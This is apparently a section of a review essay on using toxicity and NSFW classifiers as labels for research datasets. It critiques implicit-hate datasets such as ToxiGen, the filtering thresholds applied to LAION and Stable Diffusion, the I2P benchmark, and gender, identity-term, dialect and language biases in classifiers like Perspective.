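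They conclude that Perspective identifies explicit misogyny to some extent and fails to identify implicit misogyny. The average scores suggest a less severe failure, because implicit tweets scored only 0.08 below explicit ones and 0.30 above the rest. Perspective therefore does seem to respond to most of the misogyny the annotators saw. A threshold of 0.7 would miss most of the implicit tweets, but also many explicit ones. In Han and Tsvetkov's data, the averages of the two sets are more than 0.6 apart because the scores were used to define the sets. The corpora also differ in other ways, so selection can't be assumed to explain the whole difference between the two results.

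Scores for implicit tweets were almost evenly distributed, with somewhat more very low values than very high ones. Sorting these tweets by score alone would put many implicit ones in the "overt" category. A low score is therefore a poor substitute for a human judgement that a text is implicit, at least in this corpus.

Some of Perspective's low scores may also be reasonable. The annotators looked at images and watched linked videos, while Perspective scored only the text. One tweet that scored 0.20 linked to a screenshot that was part of the message. The implicit classes also include plain support for Depp, which scored 0.436 on average, and "taking a position", whose example tweet states that Heard is the perpetrator and not the victim. That tweet makes its accusation openly but without abusive words, and it might not be toxic in Jigsaw's sense even if it is misogynistic.

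ElSherief and colleagues also had people decide which texts were implicit, but only after filtering the pool automatically. They gathered 4.7 million tweets from the accounts of American hate groups and kept those containing words typical of each group's ideology. They then discarded every tweet that HateSonar, an older hate speech classifier, had classed as offensive, and any that contained a word from either of two lists of slurs and swearwords. Crowdworkers labelled about 19,000 of the remaining tweets, with three workers per tweet. Majority votes classed 4,909 tweets as implicit hate, 933 as explicit hate and 13,291 as not hateful.

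Because of the filtering, the ratio of five implicit tweets to one explicit tweet does not show how hate groups usually write. The 933 explicit tweets had passed both word lists, so workers evidently found hate that was explicit in meaning but not in vocabulary.

Their labels are open to dispute. When three trained research assistants sorted the 4,909 implicit tweets into finer categories, they rejected about 15% as not hateful. Such disagreement seems common with implicit hate. In *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets, about 16% of implicit tweets needed discussion to settle the label, compared with 6% of explicit ones. Annotators disagreed most about cultural and historical allusions, which not all of them recognised. If labels for implicit texts contain more errors, any classifier will appear to do worse on them, even if it makes no more mistakes on them than on explicit texts.

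ElSherief and colleagues tested how well Perspective could distinguish implicit hate from harmless tweets. Its precision was 50%, its recall 61% and its F1 0.55. These figures imply that about 36% of the test tweets were implicit hate and that Perspective flagged about 35% of the harmless ones. With that share of implicit hate, flagging every tweet would have given an F1 of 0.53.

This supports the belief behind Han and Tsvetkov's work that Perspective handles implicit hostility badly, and the evidence uses categories that Perspective did not define. The failure looks quite different, though, because Perspective flagged most of the implicit tweets and also many harmless ones from the same accounts. A BERT model trained on the corpus reached an F1 of 0.70. HateSonar scored 0.44, but the test was unfair to it because every tweet it had classed as offensive had already been removed from the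 pool.

Newer models also struggle with these labels. Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025), in *SMARTER*, asked language models to sort tweets from Latent Hatred into explicit, implicit and not hateful. GPT-5-chat, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a macro-F1 (the plain average of the three categories' F1 scores) of 0.51 without examples. Their best model, which was much smaller and trained on 7% of the labelled data, reached 0.69. These scores do not measure how much implicit hate the models miss, because a model that recognises a tweet as hateful but calls it explicit instead of implicit loses points in both categories. Explicit hate also counts for a third of the score, although it makes up only about 5% of the tweets and the word lists had already removed its clearest examples.

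A dataset can avoid some of this by recording toxicity and explicitness separately. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026) first labels segments of Punjabi songs as toxic or not, then labels only the toxic ones as explicit, implicit or mixed. Of 705 toxic segments, 567 were explicit, 106 implicit and 32 mixed. Strathern and Pfeffer's rule would have counted the mixed segments as explicit.

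### ToxiGen and the vocabulary test

*ToxiGen* is probably the best-known dataset of implicit toxicity. To build it, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, either hateful or harmless statements about a minority group and had it write more like them. They collected 274,186 statements about 13 groups and report that 98.2% of these are implicit, meaning that they contain no word from a list of profanities.

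The figure covers harmless statements as well as hateful ones. For example, 99.9% of the harmless statements about women are "implicit". The percentage therefore describes the vocabulary of the whole dataset and does not measure whether readers have to infer any hostility. Hartvigsen and colleagues define implicit toxicity as toxicity without swearwords or slurs, and add that it is "by definition hard to detect or find". But the definition covers only vocabulary, so experiments are needed to show whether such text is hard for classifiers to detect.

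The toxicity labels come from the prompts, so a statement counts as toxic if GPT-3's prompt contained hateful examples. Hartvigsen and colleagues checked the labels by having people rate samples. Among statements generated by the ordinary method, raters agreed with 95.2% of the non-toxic labels but only 67.7% of the toxic ones. A tester who relies on these labels will therefore count many correct "harmless" verdicts as misses. Hartvigsen and colleagues also released a test set that provides a better standard, with 792 statements each rated by three people.

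About 5% of the dataset comes from a second method, called ALICE, which is designed to generate text that a classifier is likely to misclassify. ALICE combines GPT-3's word probabilities with scores from HateBERT, a toxicity classifier, as the text is generated. After a hateful prompt, it favours words that make HateBERT's score more benign, and after a harmless prompt, it favours words that make the score more toxic. In a comparison on 125 prompts, HateBERT misclassified 26.4% of the ALICE statements and 16.8% of the ordinary ones.

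The same comparison shows a drawback of looking for text that a classifier misses. When the prompts were hateful, human raters gave ALICE statements an average toxicity of 2.97 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.75 for ordinary statements, and they agreed with only 40.3% of the toxic labels. Pushing the classifier's score down had made many statements less toxic as well as harder to detect. Similarly, a low score in Han and Tsvetkov's method may mean that Perspective missed the offensiveness of a post or that the post was not very offensive.

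Hartvigsen and colleagues also found that training on ToxiGen improved HateBERT's results on three datasets of human-written text, including Latent Hatred. This is better evidence for ToxiGen's value than the 98.2% figure, because the people who labelled those datasets did not use ToxiGen's prompts or word list.

### Recent comparisons of explicit and implicit toxicity

ToxiGen is still in use. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of toxicity benchmarks, includes a cleaned-up version with 6,541 statements. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of moderation on the streaming site Twitch, drew 20,000 hateful statements from the original for a test of implicit hate. Each statement had to come from a hateful prompt and score at least 0.8 on a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa.

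The Twitch audit's implicit statements all have high classifier scores, whereas Han and Tsvetkov called offensive posts veiled because a classifier gave them low scores. Choosing high-scoring statements is sensible if the aim is to remove those that GPT-3 failed to make hateful, but it limits the result to implicit hate that at least one classifier detects with confidence. If Twitch's filters miss such statements, better detection is clearly possible. The filters could perform worse on subtler statements, and this test would not reveal it.

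Other studies use whole datasets to represent the two categories. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) tested DExperts, a method that steers a language model away from toxic words as it writes, using RealToxicityPrompts for explicit toxicity and ToxiGen for implicit toxicity. With DExperts, 100% of GPT-2's continuations were "safe" on RealToxicityPrompts and 98.5% on ToxiGen. The researchers interpret the lower ToxiGen figure as brittleness against implicit hate.

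The comparison cannot establish that. "Safe" means that Perspective gave the continuation a score below 0.5, so hateful text that Perspective misses counts as safe. Perspective flagged the 1.5% of continuations counted as failures, and some may have been openly abusive, since an implicit prompt can have an explicit continuation. The datasets also differ in much more than explicitness. RealToxicityPrompts contains the openings of sentences from the web, most of them labelled non-toxic, while every ToxiGen statement concerns a minority group. Surana and colleagues also allowed continuations of 30 tokens for ToxiGen and only 20 for RealToxicityPrompts, which gave the model more opportunity to produce something toxic. A fairer test would compare explicit and implicit texts about the same groups and have people judge the continuations.

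Another approach is to measure implicitness on a scale. *ImpScore* (2024) introduces a model that scores how implicit a sentence is, and compares language models' accuracy on hate speech at different levels of implicitness. Because the score doesn't measure toxicity, a fall in accuracy at higher levels would be a real finding. Somebody still has to read the texts in each group, though. In one of the datasets, the most implicit group is full of nearly identical sentences, some differing only in whether they contain "clearly" or "surely", so accuracy on that group depends on little more than a single example.

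*Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs* (2026) grades combinations of images and text by a computed "covertness" score and compares detectors at different levels of covertness. It reports that its own detection method improves results on highly covert material. But the score and the method both use graphs of toxic associations, so the score may rank as covert the kind of material that the method handles well. Human judgements of covertness would be a more independent test.

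Implicit toxicity is easiest to check when the harm comes from a combination of parts. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) study sets of images that are harmless one by one but harmful together, such as scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. Annotators judge each image alone before judging the whole set, so they can confirm that no single image is harmful. OpenAI's moderation service, which received each set as one combined picture, caught only 16% of the harmful sets.

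Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each labelled the sets, and where all three agreed, their label was used provisionally. Two people then reviewed every set. Lv and colleagues later tested the same three models against the final labels, which might have favoured the models because they had helped with the labelling. But their accuracy was only between 81% and 85%, so the final labels cannot simply be copies of the models' labels, and the human reviewers probably decided a large share of them.

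## Sexual explicitness labelled by classifiers

Sexual explicitness is different from abuse. Instructions for a breast examination name body parts without insulting anybody, and a racist insult may contain nothing sexual. Researchers who need to separate sexual material from the rest usually use a classifier, as they do with toxicity. Classifiers of sexual images have also determined which images were used to train image generators.

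### Sexual content in text

Perspective API's *How it Works* lists "sexually explicit" as a separate attribute from toxicity, covering "references to sexual acts, body parts, or other lewd content". This definition describes a topic, not an attitude towards anyone. According to Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, Civil Comments, part of Detoxify's training data, also records sexual content separately, as the share of annotators who marked it.

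*Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) used Perspective's sexual explicitness attribute to find adult advertisements. The auditors translated the ads into English where necessary and scored them. To choose a threshold, they read 500 ads, 50 from each tenth of the scale. They then labelled 13,374 of 34,606 ads (39%) as sexually explicit. Sampling evenly across the scale is a good way to see where sexual ads begin, but error rates in the sample need reweighting before they apply to the whole collection, because the ads are unlikely to be spread evenly over the scale. Perspective missed some ads with double meanings, a weakness similar to its difficulty with implicit toxicity.

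Some datasets merge toxicity and sexual explicitness into one score. *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of prompts and images from the image generator Stable Diffusion, gives each prompt an "NSFW" ("not safe for work") score, the higher of Detoxify's probabilities for "toxic" and "sexually explicit". A prompt for a nude figure study can therefore get the same score as a prompt full of insults, so users can't remove only the insults using that score. *BingoGuard* (2025), a moderation system for text, grades sexual content on a separate four-level scale, with educational resources about sexual wellness at the lowest level.

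### How LAION scored images as unsafe

LAION is a non-profit organisation that publishes very large datasets for training image models. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes the organisation's best-known dataset, a list of about 5.8 billion web images with their captions. LAION built it with CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and texts as points in a shared space, so that a picture lies close to words that describe it.

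CLIP alone had sorted images in the smaller LAION-400M into "unlikely", "unsure" and "NSFW". *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that searches for words such as "Latina" and "nun" kept returning sexual images, and describes these labels as unreliable for filtering.

For LAION-5B, the team trained a dedicated classifier. They chose keywords for five categories ("neutral", "drawing", "porn", "hentai" and "sexy"), counting the last three as unsafe, and retrieved the LAION-400M images that lay close to those keywords in CLIP's space. Adding some images from two art collections brought the training set to about 682,000 images. Most of the training labels therefore came from CLIP, and the classifier also takes CLIP's representation of an image as its input. If CLIP associates women's faces with the keywords for "sexy", for example, the classifier can easily learn the same association.

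On test images that people had checked, an early version of the classifier caught 96.5% of unsafe images and wrongly flagged 8.0% of safe ones. For the final version, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) cites LAION's figure of 96.1% accuracy on 3,000 hand-labelled images.

Neither result is a good guide to precision on the web. LAION labelled 3% of its images NSFW, whereas a classifier with the early version's false alarm rate would flag 8% of a collection with no sexual images. The test images must have been harder to classify than typical web images, or the final classifier flags images less readily than the early version.

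LAION kept the flagged images in the dataset and published a score between 0 and 1 for each, so that users could set their own threshold. The score covers only sexual content. When *Into the LAIONs Den* applied the recommended threshold of 0.5 to a sample, some images with hateful captions remained.

### Thresholds decide what image generators see

Stability AI chose a much stricter threshold for Stable Diffusion 2.0. The *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives it as 0.1, so the company also excluded images with fairly low scores from training. Fortune (2022) reported that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users the company had to prevent the model from generating either children or pornography.

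The filter also removed a lot of ordinary pictures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that it "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and that users had to work harder to get good images of people. Version 2.1 followed within weeks, with a looser filter and fewer false positives. The 2.1 model card on Microsoft Azure gives the new threshold as 0.98. The company had moved the threshold across almost the whole scale, though it wanted to exclude pornography both times.

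*DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for comparing ways of selecting training data, used a retrained version of LAION's classifier. To evaluate the classifier and choose its threshold, *DataComp* ran 40,000 images through Google's SafeSearch and treated the results as labels. This can show that the two classifiers agree, but it counts any image that both get wrong as a success.

The *DataComp* team also discarded captions that scored above 0.1 on any of Detoxify's categories. Some sexual captions still passed, but the team found that a lower threshold produced too many false alarms. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) later found captions in the filtered data that advertised leaked nude pictures and hidden-camera footage.

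Developers still filter training images by classifier score. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) trains a fast image generator on LAION images that score below 0.2, a threshold that keeps over 90% of the subset it uses. *MONET* (2026), which presents an open dataset for training image generators, applies several NSFW detectors. It examines images that one detector rejected near the threshold and finds that most are mildly unsafe or even safe, with the nudity typically in sculptures and paintings. It releases that detector's scores, so others can check the threshold.

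### I2P: the same detectors label the prompts and measure success

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced a safety method and a dataset, Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), that researchers have used to test many later methods. I2P contains 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. The team searched Lexica, a public gallery of generated images, for 26 keywords and phrases in seven categories, such as violence, self-harm and sexual content. For each keyword or phrase, they took the prompts behind up to 250 images closest to it in CLIP's embedding space.

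The prompts are mostly inoffensive. Perspective rated only 1.5% of them toxic, and its scores correlated weakly with how often a prompt led to inappropriate images.

Schramowski and colleagues combined two detectors to judge the images. Q16 was trained on photographs that people in the United States had rated from "immoral" to "moral", and it flags images that it predicts would get a low rating. Those photographs included hardly any nudity, so Q16 does poorly on sexual images. The team therefore added NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, and used only its detections of exposed genitals. They counted an image as inappropriate if either detector flagged it. I2P includes an estimate of how often each prompt produces such images, and labels a prompt "hard" if most of its images are inappropriate.

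The safety method, Safe Latent Diffusion, uses no detector. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a second text, a list of unwanted concepts such as "violence" and "nudity", and at each step steers the image away from it. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt and ran the same two detectors on them. The percentages are the share of images flagged:

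| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1.4 with the strongest safety setting | Stable Diffusion 2.0, without the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35% | 6% | 29% |
| Violence | 43% | 14% | 44% |
| Shocking | 52% | 13% | 51% |
| All seven categories | 39% | 9% | 40% |

So the same detectors both described the prompts and measured the method's success. The experiment is still less circular than it might look, because a keyword search chose the prompts and the method was not trained to satisfy the detectors. The fall from 39% to 9% is a real drop in how often Q16 and NudeNet flag the images, but the team did not ask people whether they found the images inappropriate. Their user study covered image quality and how well images matched the text, on a different set of prompts.

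They do acknowledge that Q16 flags some harmless images. They estimate that its false alarm rate is roughly the share of images still flagged under the strongest setting, assuming that most of those flags are errors. If the detectors miss nothing, a 9% false alarm rate would mean that inappropriate images fell from 33% to zero, and a 3% rate would mean that they fell from 37% to 6%. Either would be a large improvement, but human labels would be needed to determine which is correct.

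Missed detections could change the result in the other direction. A sexual image with no visible genitals may pass both detectors, so a method that only covers people up slightly can appear to remove sexual content. With the medium setting, Schramowski and colleagues saw nude figures turn into figures in bikinis. They consider that acceptable, but someone building a product for children may not.

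Results for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on strictly filtered data, show that the "sexual" row reflects more than nudity. On prompts of the form "Japanese body", covering 50 countries, NudeNet found nudity in 36% of version 1.4's images and 12% of version 2.0's. On I2P's sexual prompts, the combined detectors' rate fell only from 35% to 29%. Q16 may have been flagging something other than nudity in many of those images.

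### Comparing later methods on I2P

Developers of later methods often keep the prompts and NudeNet but change what counts as unsafe. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) counts exposed body parts that NudeNet detects with a confidence of at least 0.6. *Haste Makes Waste?* uses a threshold of 0.2 and classes an image as unsafe if it shows any of five exposed parts, including buttocks and female breasts, whereas Schramowski and colleagues counted only genitals. Comparing numbers across these papers requires running the detector again under one definition.

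Within one paper, the differences between the best methods are now very small. *SafeDiffusion-R1* reports 646 detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4, between 18 and 23 for recent competing methods, and 15 for its own strongest version. All of these methods clearly reduce what NudeNet detects. But if detections occur independently, the difference between counts of 15 and 18 has a standard error of nearly 6, so a lead of three could easily be due to chance. One image can contain several detections, which makes chance variation larger.

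The detector's mistakes also matter more when so few detections are left. Suppose one method leaves 20 nude images and NudeNet detects 18 of them, while another leaves 40 in an unusual painterly style and NudeNet detects 14. The second method would score better despite leaving twice as many nude images.

Another problem is that I2P's "hard" label depends on the images one model happened to produce. Suppose the detectors flag 40% of a prompt's images in the long run, and a prompt is "hard" if they flag at least six out of ten. About one in six such prompts will get the label by luck, but new sets of ten images from those prompts will average only four flags. A method tested on hard prompts can therefore appear to help even if it does nothing. Developers can avoid this by also generating new images from the original model for comparison.

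*UnsafeBench* (2024) provides a better standard for the detectors. It tests Q16, NudeNet and other classifiers on 10,000 human-labelled images from LAION-5B and Lexica. To check a claim about a new safety method, people would still need to look at a sample of that method's images, particularly those the detectors passed.

### Audits of nudity and "racy" classifiers

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, measured false alarms in three classifiers: an older neural network (NSFW-CNN), LAION's classifier, and the safety checker in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used two photo collections in which annotators had recorded the perceived gender and skin tone of the people shown, and treated every photo as safe. These are the shares flagged in the first collection, Google Conceptual Captions, which comes from the open web:

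| Classifier | Women | Men | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| LAION's classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 1.6% |

Some of LAION's 18.5% may not be error. Nobody checked each photo for sexual content, and web photos of women may include more lingerie and swimwear than photos of men. The second collection, MSCOCO, is a better test because it shows mostly everyday scenes. LAION's classifier still flagged 5.1% of women there and 0.8% of men. Leu and colleagues also traced which parts of an image raised the score. For LAION's classifier, these were mainly faces, especially women's.

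The results on skin tone are less certain. Only 1,048 of the web photos showed people with darker skin, LAION's classifier flagged about 20 of them, and the comparison does not hold gender constant. The same classifier flagged 12.3% of people who looked 15 to 29, 3.5% of those who looked 30 to 64 and 1.2% of children. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged children most often, at 9.1%, and many of the flagged photos showed babies without clothes or in nappies.

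This audit probably explains much of what happened to Stable Diffusion 2.0. LAION's classifier flagged one of 11,685 photos without people, compared with 7.5% of the web photos with people. Filtering those web photos with it would cut the share of women from 36% to 32%. Leu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7, while Stability AI used 0.1, which removes everything that 0.7 does and more.

Leu and colleagues did not measure how often the classifiers missed pornography, partly because downloading and holding sexual images raises ethical problems. A classifier with few false alarms in their table could still miss most pornography.

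The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) tested commercial services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon on hundreds of photos. Some of these services score how "racy", or sexually suggestive, an image is. Microsoft's service classified a photo demonstrating a clinical breast examination as "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and Google's gave it the top score for raciness. Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity", which may be accurate if the label only means that the photo shows a bare breast. Microsoft's service also gave a raciness score of 96% to a photo of two women in underwear and 14% to one of two men in underwear.

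The journalists chose the photos themselves and published no overall error rates, so their examples do not show how common such mistakes are. Microsoft said its initial results did not suggest that false positives were disproportionately common for women. The most informative test changed only whether a bra was in the photo. One of the journalists, a man, scored below 22% for raciness when he posed bare-chested, 97% when he put on a bra and 99% when someone held the bra next to him. A test of one person is weak evidence about averages, but it shows that an item of women's clothing could raise the score without more bare skin.

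*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three NSFW classifiers on artistic nudes and found that their performance varied with the gender of the figure and the style of the work.

Even a classifier that made no mistakes could treat women and men differently, because some definitions of explicit content do. The written policy in *SafeVision* (2025), an image moderation model, has a rule for women who are topless or bottomless and cover themselves with their hands. The five body parts in *Haste Makes Waste?* include exposed female breasts but not male ones. Many people would defend such rules, and better training data would not remove their effect. A dataset's users need the written definition to tell a biased error from a rule that the classifier applied correctly. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) provides a more usable definition,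 with separate written rules for pornographic images, suggestive images and suggestive cartoons.

These errors also affect research on sexual bias in image generators, because it often uses the same kind of detector. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) compares NSFW detection rates in generated images by gender and race. If a detector flags women more readily than men in equally innocent pictures, part of any gender gap in those rates comes from the detector. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses an NSFW classifier trained on 100,000 synthetically labelled images, but also measures the fraction of the visible person that is bare body skin, excluding the face. That measure can't distinguish a swimmer from a pornographic model, but it should be much less sensitive to whether the face looks like a woman's.

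## Biases that pass from classifiers into labels

Text classifiers make more mistakes about some groups than others, just as some image classifiers flag photos of women more readily than photos of men. When researchers use a classifier's outputs as labels, these uneven mistakes do more damage than the same number of random ones.

Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 posts, 100 of them toxic. A classifier finds 80% of the toxic posts in both groups, but it wrongly flags 5% of group A's harmless posts and 15% of group B's:

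| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 45 | 135 |
| Posts labelled toxic | 125 | 215 |

A researcher who trusts these labels will report that group B is 72% more toxic than group A, although the groups behave alike. If the classifier had spread its 180 false alarms evenly, the dataset would record 170 toxic posts for each group. Both counts would still be too high. Evenly spread errors do not make similar groups look different, but they do shrink real differences. If group B had really written 200 toxic posts, the counts would be 170 and 240, so a twofold difference would look like a 1.4-fold one.

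In general, if a share $p$ of a group's posts is toxic, and the classifier has recall $r$ and flags a share $f$ of harmless posts, the share it labels toxic is

$$q = rp + f(1-p)$$

For two groups with the same $p$ and $r$, the recorded shares differ by $(f_B - f_A)(1-p)$. Collecting more posts does not shrink this gap and only makes it look more certain. The distortion is also worse when toxicity is rare. With 10 toxic posts per group instead of 100, the recorded counts would be about 58 and 157.

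Lopsided errors can hide a real difference too. Group A would have to write 220 toxic posts to reach group B's count of 215.

An ordinary check against human labels can miss this bias, because the classifier labels 89% of the 2,000 posts correctly whether its false alarms are spread evenly across groups or fall more heavily on some. To detect it, researchers need error rates for each group, which requires knowing who wrote each post or whom it is about.

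### Identity terms and Jigsaw's response

Merely mentioning a group can raise a toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues report that in Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Jigsaw, showed how imbalanced training data can cause this. It used comments from Wikipedia talk pages and tested for the bias with artificial sentences containing common identity terms. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, in which toxicity classifiers predicted that "Some people are gay" is toxic and that "Some people are straight" is not.

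A classifier can learn a bias even from correctly labelled comments. If people in the training comments mostly use "gay" as an insult, a model can learn that the word predicts toxicity. *Lost in Moderation* found neutral terms for minority groups in sentences from HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, and 85% of those sentences had a hate speech label. A model that flagged every such sentence would usually be right on that dataset but usually wrong on a forum where gay people talk about their lives.

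Jigsaw responded by adding harmless examples to balance the training data. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) then introduced measures that compare the whole distribution of scores between groups, so the result does not depend on one threshold. The paper also came with a large public test set of real online comments, which are a better guide to ordinary use than artificial sentences. Jigsaw later ran a public competition on the problem. Hartmann and colleagues call this openness rare among commercial providers, and warn that Perspective's faults are well documented partly because Jigsaw published so much about it.

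In 2024, *Lost in Moderation* tested Perspective and four commercial services for the same bias. It replaced terms for minority groups with terms for the corresponding majority group and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. The test used about 25,700 pairs of artificial sentences, built from Dixon and colleagues' templates, and 9,200 pairs from HateXplain. Since only one term changes, the test does not depend on whether posts about different groups are equally hard to judge.

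LGBTQIA+ terms raised the average score on every service. The auditors report an average gap of 0.24 for "gay", enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.3 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5. Terms for Asian and Latino people showed little such bias, and the Latino terms often scored lower than "white".

The auditors also read 928 false alarms on two datasets, HateXplain and ToxiGen, and looked for the cause of each one. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a score. The last column below gives the share of these false alarms in which an otherwise neutral sentence scored high because of an identity term:

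| Service | Harmless ToxiGen statements flagged | Hateful ToxiGen statements missed | False alarms due to an identity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 20% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 35.5% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 15% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 6% |

(OpenAI's error rates imply an accuracy of about 81% on this balanced set, but the audit reports 70%, so at least one of its figures must be wrong.)

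Perspective did best on identity terms, which suggests that Jigsaw's work helped. It is harder to tell how much, because the audit compares Perspective with its rivals in 2024, not with its own earlier model. Perspective had few false alarms on ToxiGen partly because it flagged little there, and it missed three quarters of the hateful statements.

Such errors can badly distort a dataset. Google's general-purpose language service, which is separate from Perspective, flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jews as toxic, although only half of them were. A researcher who used those labels would conclude that almost all statements about Jews are toxic.

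### Dialect, reclaimed slurs and swearing

Classifiers can also respond to a writer's dialect. *Lost in Moderation* cites Sap and colleagues (2019), who found that surface features of African-American English were more strongly correlated with hate speech than those of "White-Aligned English". *How toxic is antisemitism?* (Mihaljević and Steffen, 2023) cites the same work as showing that Perspective gives significantly higher scores to texts in African-American English.

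Showing that a classifier is biased against a dialect requires comparing its scores for harmless posts in each dialect, because a higher average score could mean that one set of posts really contains more abuse. People who understand both dialects need to judge which posts are harmless. A rater who saw a comment out of context and did not know the dialect could easily have mistaken a friendly expression for an attack.

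In the 2024 audit, dialect accounted for 5% of the Perspective false alarms that the auditors read, and 1% to 7% of those from the other services. These percentages depend on how many posts in African-American English the test data contained, so they do not measure how often Perspective wrongly flags that dialect.

Reclaimed slurs are a related problem. Drag queens, for example, often use slurs and mock insults affectionately with each other. Dias Oliva and colleagues (2021) studied how Perspective treats drag queens' speech, and *Lost in Moderation* summarises their result as systematic over-moderation of LGBTQIA+ communities and counter-speech (speech that answers hate). A dataset labelled by score could therefore record a friendly community as abusive.

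Perspective still had difficulty with slurs in the 2024 audit, where they accounted for 23% of its sampled false alarms, the highest share of the five services. "Queer" was one of the five terms that contributed most to its false alarms on ToxiGen. The auditors counted reclaimed language separately and found none among Perspective's false alarms, compared with 10% for OpenAI's service. But a reclaimed slur is hard to recognise without knowing who wrote it, so the 23% may include some.

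Kumar and colleagues collected 107,620 comments posted in 2019 and 2020 and had five people rate each one. They counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". Only about half of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or more were toxic by this standard, and 37% of those it scored between 0.8 and 0.9.

That alone is weak evidence of bias, because when toxic texts are rare, even an unbiased classifier's score of 0.9 can correspond to only a 50% chance of toxicity. The standard for toxicity was also strict, because a comment with a median rating of "slightly toxic" counted as harmless.

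Kumar and colleagues then looked at the comments on which Perspective and the participants disagreed most. Of the 100 that Perspective overrated most, 82% contained profanity that the participants did not find toxic. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, while all five raters found it not at all toxic. These were extreme cases, and profanity's share of all false alarms could be much lower. Perspective was also sensitive to spacing. It gave "nofuckingbody" a score of 0.21 and the same words with spaces a score of 0.93.

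Jigsaw has replaced the model that Kumar and colleagues tested. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tried its successor on 18 harmless examples with swearwords, such as delight at getting a job. The new model rated all 18 toxic, and GPT-3 flagged 83% of them. This shows that the new architecture had not solved the problem, but Perspective's 100% rate is not an estimate of its error rate on ordinary swearing. The researchers wrote the examples to expose weaknesses, and had first tried some of their benchmark's sentences on Perspective.

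Piedras and colleagues note that swearing habits differ by gender and race. A classifier that penalises swearing can therefore raise false alarms at a higher rate for some groups than for others, even if it has learned nothing about the groups.

### German text

Comparing toxicity between languages is difficult because people may really be ruder in one language than in another. To avoid this problem, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Bias*, scored the same tweets in two languages. They machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions with Perspective. The German versions scored higher, with a median difference of 0.085. For Italian tweets and their English translations, the median difference was close to zero.

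Machine translation might have toned down the German insults. To check, Nogara and colleagues also translated Italian tweets into German, and report similar results. German Wikipedia summaries also score high, which suggests that translation is not the cause, since such texts should contain few insults to lose.

A small shift in the median score can cause a large proportional change in the number of texts above a high threshold, because few texts score that high. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove about ten times as many of the German tweets as of their English translations. Across all the thresholds tested, the median increase in removals was about 430%. Nogara and colleagues also report that the gap in scores between the two versions widens as the German score rises (correlation 0.9). Part of that correlation is automatic, because they calculated the gap from the German score.

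This bias could easily have affected published findings. Nogara and colleagues point to a study by Hoseini and colleagues, who used Perspective to score messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory and found German messages more toxic than English ones. The finding may still be true, but the scores alone are not enough to establish it.

Nogara and colleagues collected their scores in 2022 and 2023. *HateDay* later tested Perspective on German tweets, but it measured how well the identity-attack score ranks tweets within each language. Adding the same amount to every German score would not change that ranking, so the test cannot show whether the bias persisted.

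Perspective has also scored toxic text too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ghosh and colleagues in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A dataset labelled with a single threshold for all languages would overstate toxicity in German and might miss it in Hindi.

### Hate that classifiers miss

The worked example had equal recall for both groups, but classifiers also miss more hate against some groups than against others. If two kinds of hate are equally common, and a classifier with no false alarms has 80% recall for one and 40% for the other, the second will look half as common as the first.

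Mihaljević and Steffen tested Perspective on 3,642 German posts from Telegram and Twitter, about 19% of which expressed or discussed antisemitism. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective missed about a third of the explicitly antisemitic posts and more than half of the posts that used coded antisemitic language or compared pandemic rules to the persecution of Jews. If Perspective also scored these posts too high because they were in German, it might miss even more antisemitism in other languages.

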